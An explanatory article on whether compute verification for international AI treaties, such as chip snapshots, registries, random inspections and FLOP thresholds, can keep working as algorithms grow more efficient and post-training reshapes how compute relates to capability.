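# Can compute verification survive changes in AI training methods and hardware?

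## How does compute verification work, and what does it take for granted?

Compute verification means monitoring chips and data centres, which supply processing power ("compute"), to check that nobody trains or runs artificial intelligence in breach of a law or treaty. Governments began to pay close attention to the most capable AI models only around 2023, and researchers then began to ask how rival states could trust each other to hold back. Many modelled their designs on nuclear arms control, which lets inspectors count and watch machinery so that neither side has to take the other's word. These designs remain largely untried, and the researchers made them with one particular way of building AI in mind.

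### Training a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A leading model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and they get their values from training rather than from a programmer.

The weights start out random. The computer feeds the network a batch of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a formula turns its mistakes into a single number, the loss. Calculus then yields the gradient of the loss: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The computer shifts all the weights a small way in the direction that lowers the loss:

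w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t))

Here w(t) is all the weights after t steps, L is the loss on the current batch, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. A large run repeats this update with a new batch each time, thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. This is gradient-based training, and practically all of today's leading models are trained this way.

The amount of arithmetic needed to train a model is easy to estimate. A FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s measures how many a chip does each second. As a rule of thumb, each token of training text (a word or part of a word) takes six FLOP per weight, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradient. DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023),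 a paper on verification, lists a similar figure of 5.76 × 10^23. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a yardstick, does roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. At full speed, one H100 would take about 18 years to train Chinchilla.

Developers train large models on many AI accelerators at once. These are data-centre processors specialised for matrix arithmetic, with fast memory and fast links to neighbouring chips. The weights of a large model do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so engineers split them into shards and put one on each chip. The chips have to exchange results at every gradient step, and slow links would leave them idle. Fast links are the main difference between an accelerator and a good gaming card. According to Shavit, Nvidia's H100 accelerator exchanges data with other chips at 900 gigabytes a second, against 64 for its RTX 4090 gaming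 card. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents to add up capacity across different chips.

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of general data. They then refine it in post-training, partly on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and gradient steps make the better attempts more likely. Much of the work is therefore inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs. Inference involves no gradient and much less traffic between chips than gradient steps do.

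The basic difficulty for a verifier is that most chips that run AI can also train it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The *Summary* of its research on verification mechanisms describes a hypothetical case in which someone insists, under a ban on large training runs, that their chips only do inference. Other states would need a way to check this claim.

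### Why chips, and not something else

Besides compute, AI development needs data, algorithms, electricity and skilled people, and inspectors could in principle track any of these. One reason to track compute is that the most capable models tend to be those that took the most compute to train. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

Compute is also more practical to track than the other inputs to AI training. Data and algorithms fit on a small drive, and anyone can copy them. Electricity has too many other uses. Accelerators are physical objects with few uses outside heavy computing, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Only a handful of factories make them, and they are expensive. Sixteen H100s, a very small cluster, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

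Nuclear inspections are a precedent for monitoring how people use equipment instead of banning it. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades checking which one they are used for. Shavit saw the same problem in AI, since companies train harmful and beneficial models on identical hardware, using different code and data.

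### The compute thresholds

Because compute can be expressed as a number, a law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which some duty or prohibition applies. Two laws with such thresholds are in force. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer then owes extra safety duties. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the obligations for high-risk uses. A guide to the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), records no rollback of anything already in force, and the rules for general-purpose models had applied since 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and includes the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning.

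In both places, the count starts with the developer's own figures, and neither law requires monitors on chips. A regulator that can demand documents and impose fines may be able to accept this, but two rival governments could not. Researchers have designed verification schemes mainly for such governments.

Treaty drafts go further and would ban training above some limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early one, with a "Moratorium Threshold" that states would promise not to cross. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four give figures. One of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full treaty text by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's technical governance team, which the United States and China would sign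 first. The other three, all from 2025, are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
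| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. About 32 H100s running at full speed for a year can perform 10^24 FLOP, and 10^27 would take 32,000 of them. The gap is partly due to a difference in caution. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous and that a limit set too high could be disastrous, so the limit should be low. Theirs falls just below models that were already on the market, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement puts the number of models above 10^25 at about 30 as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

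The limits on speed determine how long a violation would take, and so how long other states would have to notice it. A cluster at Miotti's ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach the 10^27 FLOP at which training becomes illegal, while one at Aguirre's ceiling would need less than four months. The MIRI draft leaves a gap for small clusters. At full speed, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, would reach only half of the 10^24 FLOP limit in a year but would pass the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. Real clusters run well below full speed, so passing the post-training limit would take several months, but it would still be possible.

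None of these drafts is close to becoming law, and no treaty limiting training compute is in force as of December 2026. The closest thing to a negotiation is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China agreed to open in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes enforcement or verification, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but the agreement appears in no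 written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Also in September, 22 political leaders went further and called on the United Nations to consider a body, modelled on the IAEA, that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign (The Tribune, *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, 2026). President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, but according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, it places no legal obligation on any of them. Verification is therefore still at the design stage, and we can ask what would make each design fail.

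### The parts of a verification scheme

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, gives the clearest overview of the designs. It describes two roles, both borrowed from computer security. The prover, which could be a company or a whole state, must show that it is complying. The verifier, which could be a rival government or an international agency, checks. The prover would first declare what large clusters it owns and what it has done with them, using technology that keeps its models and data secret from the verifier. The remaining steps test whether these declarations are true, and then whether they are complete.

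Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP, and a company declares that its cluster of 10,000 H100s spent the past month on inference and one small training run. The verifier has to establish that the cluster did this work (subgoal 1A in Baker and colleagues' terms). One way is recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work on chips that both sides trust and checking whether the output matches. An accurate declaration can still describe a violation, so the verifier also has to check the declared work against the rules (subgoal 1B), for instance by adding up the FLOP of the training run or testing what the finished model can do.

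The company may also have run work that it didn't declare. Ten thousand H100s can do at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a month. If the declared work comes to 1.4 × 10^25, the remaining 1.2 × 10^25 is enough to hide an illegal run. Finding such gaps is called compute accounting (subgoal 2A). No cluster reaches its theoretical maximum, so the verifier must estimate how fast this cluster could realistically have run the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved technical problems. Finally, the company may have a second cluster that it never declared. Looking for hidden capacity (subgoal 2B) requires a chip registry, which records who owns each accelerator and where it is, along with satellite images, informants and inspections.

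A cheat will look for the easiest of the four to get past. If a scheme would catch false declarations nine times in ten but hidden clusters only once in five, the chance of catching a careful violator is about one in five. Baker and colleagues add that someone could commit small violations at several points and pool the results. Other papers have adopted their labels. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes a device that captures a cluster's data traffic for later checking, which addresses 1A and 2A but not hidden clusters. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals and found that, overall, they gave more attention to controlling known facilities than to finding unknown ones.

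For evidence, the RAND paper proposes six largely independent sources, which it calls layers:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between them
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Verification has many layers so that if one fails, the others can still work. Some layers are much closer to ready than others. States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

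The scheme applies only to large-scale activity, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They chose this limit because checking smaller work would mean intruding on modest clusters and even home computers, and because small violations are hard to tell from measurement error. The limit is sensible, but it would exclude any dangerous model that could be built on a smaller scale.

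### What the designs depend on

Shavit published the first full design two years before the RAND paper. In it, firmware (the low-level software built into a chip) saves a weight snapshot, a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, at random moments. The developer keeps a record of each training run detailed enough for a verifier to repeat sampled segments and compare the results, a method known as proof of learning. Governments track chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of their owners. Inspectors pick chips from the directory at random, checking enough of them that they are likely to find at least one from any big illegal run. Together, these measures mean that a violator would have to use chips the verifier knows about, those chips would hold traces of the run, and only a true record of the run should explain the traces.

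Shavit wrote that the usefulness of his proposal "depends on the continued importance of large-scale training", and he noted that researchers disagreed about how long that would last. Scher and colleagues later proposed an international agreement that they think would be sufficient if states adopted it soon. But they expect that any successful alternative to deep learning, the neural-network approach behind current models, would probably use far less compute, and that their agreement "would not be robust" to it. They would therefore restrict research into such alternatives as well as large training runs. Baker and colleagues are less worried about the near term. In 2025 they judged that frontier AI still needed thousands of specialised chips despite efficient new models such as DeepSeek's R1, though they too doubted that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely.

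Behind these admissions lie six separate assumptions about how people build AI. They could fail at different times and for unrelated reasons.

| Assumption | What it gives the verifier | A doubt on record |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability needs a lot of compute | A FLOP limit can separate the models that matter from the rest | Scher and colleagues expect other approaches to AI to need far less |
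| Developers spend that compute in identifiable training runs | Inspectors can add up the FLOP of one run and compare the total with a limit | Scher and colleagues see early signs of change in models that improve through longer inference |
| Training follows gradient steps | Saved weights and repeated segments can expose a false record | Shavit deals only with deep learning |
| Training happens in large connected clusters | Cooling equipment, power draw and traffic between chips can reveal a big run | MIRI warns that watching large data centres encourages cheats to spread a run over many small ones |
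| Training needs specialised accelerators | Rules can leave personal computers alone | Shavit cites early work on training with consumer chips, at a substantial cost in speed |
| Those chips come from few suppliers | A registry can list every new chip from the factory onwards | Scher and colleagues think the bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer states wait |

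## How fast does a fixed compute limit lose its grip as algorithms improve?

Every limit in the treaty drafts is a fixed number of FLOP, but the compute a developer needs to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes gains in algorithmic efficiency as software improvements, meaning better algorithms and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. One such gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and another from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

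Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP because a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer can legally train an equally dangerous model a year later with 10^25 FLOP. The states can leave the limit unchanged and lose control of that capability, or they can keep lowering it and have to detect smaller and smaller runs. How soon they must choose depends on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that differ widely.

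### Measuring the rate

Researchers first measured algorithmic progress in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) looked at the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, and concluded that better algorithms were having about as large an effect as Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips. For language models, the usual estimate became that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. That estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, which used data from 2012 to 2023.

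In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a new method and got a higher estimate. Comparing models over long periods is hard because models master most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, within a year or two, and the scores then no longer distinguish between them. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, much as a chess site rates both its players and its puzzles. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is rated 1.60 and GPT-5 is rated 2.65.

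They then related each model's capability C to the compute F that went into training it:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by multiplying the compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed only in compute. They found three such families of four models each, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year of such progress, a developer can reach the same C with ln F lower by 0.297/0.168, so the compute required falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

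The sixfold yearly gain is a loose central estimate, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Most of the spread comes from k, because the first two LLaMA families imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while LLaMA 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also made the same estimate for the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, and got a ninefold yearly gain, with a range of 3 to 40. Ninefold may be the better guide for verification, since a developer trying to stay under a legal limit would use the most efficient training method available.

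Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. They say gains might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to check. If gains are faster at larger scales, very low limits will erode more slowly than high ones.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It estimates that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong objected that the data include models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Such models are easy to match with less compute. The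 objection seems right about the pace of research, but it matters less to a verifier, because if an inefficiently trained model is dangerous, a model that matches it with less compute is dangerous too.

At the other end, the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts only improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as changes to the network design or to the way weights are updated. It treats other improvements, such as methods for handling longer texts, as separate kinds of progress. It estimates that the core improvements have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

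The gap between these figures is large enough to change what a treaty could achieve. A tenfold fall in the compute needed to train a model takes it from California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP to the EU's 10^25.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core learning algorithm only | 1.3-fold | About 9 years |
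| Ho and others in 2024, pretraining only | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9-fold | 13 months |
| MIRI, low estimate | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60-fold | 7 months |

Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This figure is easy to confuse with those above, but it measures what a user pays to get answers from a finished model. It therefore also reflects the cost of hardware and does not show how much compute went into training.

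All the estimates in the table use models from 2025 or earlier, and the pace may have changed since. OpenAI recently published a measure of pretraining loss for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. A lower loss can come from more compute as well as from better algorithms, so the change does not give a new rate of efficiency improvement, but it is a reason to distrust the earlier estimates.

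### How many chips must inspectors check?

If states respond by lowering the limit each year, their inspectors have to find smaller runs among the same chips. Shavit worked out how much labour that takes. In his scheme of random weight snapshots and random inspections, one snapshot from an illegal run is enough to expose it. The calculation needs seven quantities:

- H, the compute in FLOP of the run that the verifier wants to catch
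- C, the number of chips in the stock
- a, the FLOP that one chip performs in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
- T_m, the number of days in one round of inspections
- f, the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day
- p, the probability of detection that the verifier wants

A violator needs at least H/(aT) chips to finish the run in T days. If an inspector picks one chip at random out of C, the chance that it took part is therefore H/(aTC). The chip must also have saved a snapshot. Snapshots come at random, at f per day, so the chance that a chip has saved at least one during a round is 1 − e^(−fT_m). Multiplying the two gives the chance q that a single inspection exposes the run:

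q = H(1 − e^(−fT_m)) / (aTC)

All of n inspections miss with probability (1 − q)^n, and the verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p. That requires n ≥ ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q). When q is tiny, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, and the expression simplifies to n ≈ ln(1/(1 − p))/q. Inspectors have the T days of the run in which to make these visits, so a year's work is n × 365/T. The T cancels:

inspections per year ≈ 365 × ln(1/(1 − p)) × aC / [H(1 − e^(−fT_m))]

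Because T drops out, a violator gains little by using fewer chips for a longer time. Inspectors are less likely to pick one of those chips in any one round, but the run lasts through more rounds. Shavit calculated that a run a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either. Each chip is less likely to hold a snapshot, but the run produces just as many snapshots overall, spread across more chips for inspectors to find.

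Shavit's example was a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a model four times the size of Chinchilla would need, and a stock of ten million H100s, each of which performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. He assumed a snapshot every ten days on average, rounds of 30 days, and a 90% chance of detection. Then ln(1/(1 − p)) is 2.30, aC/H is 87.3, and the snapshot term is 0.95, which gives about 77,000 inspections a year. Shavit expected one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners ship the chips to a central site, so 77 inspectors would be enough. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

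Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach 2H, because a snapshot is evidence of a violation only if the run had already passed the limit H when the chip saved it. Before that point, the owner could still have stopped legally. A verifier who wants to catch violators at H has to halve H in the formula, which doubles the number of inspections.

Most of the inspection labour in the example comes from covering the whole world's stock of chips. A single company with 100,000 H100s would need only about 770 inspections a year. But several companies could each contribute a few chips to a joint run, perhaps on their government's orders, and an inspector who checked one company would see only a small part of the run. Shavit solves this by treating all owners as a single owner.

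H is in the denominator, so lowering it to match gains in efficiency raises the number of inspections by the same factor. If the compute needed for the same capability falls sixfold each year, the verifier needs about 460,000 inspections after one year and 2.8 million after two. A larger or faster stock of chips also requires more inspections, because the formula uses only the stock's total speed, aC. No registry gives today's total, but every further ten million H100-equivalents adds 77,000 inspections a year at the original H. When Shavit compared his scheme with the IAEA, he allowed for several years of growth by assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. He estimated that ten million was more than five times the world's stock in 2022.

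| Limit lowered to match a sixfold yearly gain | Ten million H100s | Ten million chips, each three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 77,000 inspections, 77 inspectors | 232,000 inspections, 232 inspectors |
| After one year | 460,000 inspections, 460 inspectors | 1.4 million inspections, 1,400 inspectors |
| After two years | 2.8 million inspections, 2,800 inspectors | 8.3 million inspections, 8,300 inspectors |

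A force of 280 inspectors would be too small after about nine months with the slower chips, and after little more than a month with the faster ones. By the second year, inspectors would be making 8.3 million visits to a stock of ten million chips, so random sampling would take almost as much work as checking every chip once a year.

The verifier has few ways to bring these numbers down. More frequent snapshots only push the 0.95 in the formula towards 1, which saves 5% at most. Settling for a 50% chance of detection instead of 90% cuts the work by 70%, but a sixfold yearly gain would cancel that saving in eight months. Chips could send their own snapshots remotely, as Shavit would prefer, but he assumes that a government with unlimited physical access to a chip can break its security features, so someone still has to check for tampering. Governments could afford thousands of inspectors if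 they believed the danger was serious. But the number needed would keep multiplying, and small runs are also easier to hide in places that aren't listed in any directory.

### Do the newest models still need the most compute?

Shavit anticipated this problem. He suggested that the most concerning training runs may be those near the frontier, where models gain abilities that no earlier model had. Those runs should stay large, and larger runs take fewer inspections to catch. He calculated that among ten million H100s, catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 6,000 inspections a year, and catching one of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP takes 58.

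Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that when efficiency improves, more developers can afford to reach an existing level of performance, but developers who already have a lot of compute also get more out of it. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others catch up later. The historical trend fits this argument. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems doubled about every six months over 13 years.

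The argument works best for a rule meant to give society time to adjust to each new capability, and is much weaker for a rule meant to prevent anyone from having a particular capability. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is still dangerous two years later, when many more people can afford to train one like it. Pilz and his co-authors accepted this, and advised governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widespread.

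A fixed limit also depends on frontier training compute rising in absolute terms, and the latest evidence complicates that assumption. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released this year with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include systems that set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic had expected otherwise. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted that the company had described Sonnet 3.7 as below 10^26 FLOP but had said that future models would be much bigger.

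Most of this year's Claude models therefore fall below California's threshold. The 10^27 FLOP bans that Miotti and Aguirre proposed would have stopped none of them, although their licensing rules would have applied to any model above 10^25. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would work better, since a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds it by a factor of fifty.

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover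 more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', because he believes Anthropic's training is more efficient.

A proposal known as Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that verifiers would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that if a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, unwatched clusters could become dangerous much sooner. Another user replied that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

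Vladimir Nesov, who also replied to backslashN, was less alarmed. Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models released this year, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's most capable line, may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that improvements since then have cut the compute needed to about a third. A new model of the same quality would then still take 10^26 FLOP, and a better one would take more. He also expects the company's next big pretraining run, planned for January 2027, to reach about 1.5 × 10^27. These are an outsider's guesses, and he lowered some earlier ones after Kaplan's disclosure. But they fit Shavit's reply that the best model at any moment is still the one that took the most compute. The expectation that the best models would soon be far above 10^26 has failed, and so has any threshold that relied on it.

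METR's findings about Anthropic are further evidence that capability can grow quickly without more training compute. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

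### Does a compute limit slow the research that erodes it?

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If finding better algorithms requires large experiments, a treaty that restricts compute also slows the efficiency gains that undermine it, so its limits last longer than the table of rates suggests.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) studied 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP used to train every model for that paper, including side experiments, and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the improvements researchers could still have developed under a cap on either total FLOP or hardware speed. Barnett works at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on the answer.

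About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations studied could still have been developed under severe compute caps. One cap limited total operations to what it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Another limited researchers to the speed of eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer needed only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which were far older and slower than the H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of FLOP. Most of these nine were ways to do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers could show that they worked without training a whole model, although some required a large cluster for a short time.

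The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, twice Barnett's hardware cap. At least half of these innovations would therefore have been possible on unmonitored hardware, which helps explain why the draft would restrict research as well as chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US chip export controls were unlikely to do so in rival countries.

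His data also show a trend that favours the verifier. Among innovations that took more than negligible FLOP, the operations used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Hardware performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trends continue, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and hardware as fast as about 1,000 H100s. A cap set at that level might slow algorithmic progress.

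Barnett's study understates the importance of compute in some ways and overstates it in others. He counted only published experiments, and failed attempts probably took a lot of compute as well. He left out the larger runs that developers often need before they trust an idea at full scale, and he could not see the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Including these would make compute look more important. However, the researchers he studied had plenty of chips and little reason to economise. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that need little compute to test. He also excluded post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

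More recently, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that compute plays a bigger role. METR had attributed 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI doing research work. Tadepalli replied that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. After he accounted for this, AI's share fell below half, which he took as a reason to regulate research compute. He used a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, though he says his main conclusion does not depend on that exact formula.

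The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much a treaty could slow algorithmic progress. With labour unchanged, a tenfold cut in research compute would slow progress to about 0.35 (0.1^0.45) of its former pace. If "progress" means the logarithm of efficiency, a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.9-fold, and the compute needed for a given capability would take three and a half years to fall tenfold instead of 15 months. The slowdown could be greater, because AI systems now do part of the research labour and they also need compute. It could be smaller if researchers turned to the kind of low-compute experiments that produced half of the innovations on Barnett's list.

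## Does training compute still track capability when work moves beyond pretraining?

A government can respond to better algorithms by lowering its compute limit, though this requires more inspections. A lower limit only helps if training compute relates to capability in roughly the same way from one model to the next, as it did for some years. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the compute used to train a model, according to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. More compute meant a larger network and more text, which usually produced a more capable model.

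The article describes three ways in which training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. A FLOP spent on reinforcement learning can add far more capability than a FLOP spent on pretraining. Developers also spend compute on supporting work outside both pretraining and post-training, such as building a second model to grade the first. And a finished model can do more without further training if its users give it more computing time or tools such as a web browser. Lowering the compute limit solves none of these problems, because they concern what people count toward it.

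### What the EU counts

The EU has the most detailed rules for counting training compute. The AI Act covers the compute used in all activities meant to improve a model before deployment. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions that the Commission expects to change.

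| Compute spent on | In the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which grade answers in reinforcement learning | No |
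| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

Developers can choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the figure is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no technical way to tell whether a developer had avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

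The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Reinforcement learning

In the first reasoning models, a small amount of reinforcement learning added a lot of capability. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, it scored 95% against 50%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on top of GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The same amount of additional pretraining would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from o1 spending longer on each answer, not from the extra training.

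DeepSeek's R1-Zero made a similar jump, from 10% on a 2024 mathematics contest when reinforcement learning began to 71% after 8,000 steps. A compute counter would record those steps as an increase of about 20% over the compute used in pretraining.

There does not seem to be a stable factor by which regulators could multiply post-training FLOP before adding them to the rest of a model's training compute. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts the post-training at roughly 10^26 FLOP and sees little improvement from it, though he calls this evidence inconclusive. The first FLOP of reinforcement learning probably add a lot of capability and later ones much less. If so, simply adding pretraining and post-training FLOP underestimates the capability of a model with a little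 reinforcement learning and may overestimate that of a model with a lot.

MIRI's draft treaty addresses this crudely with a separate limit on post-training. If R1-Zero took about as much compute in total as DeepSeek's R1, its reinforcement learning used around 7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times what the draft would allow. Inspectors enforcing such a limit would have caught this, but only if they could tell post-training apart from other work on the same chips.

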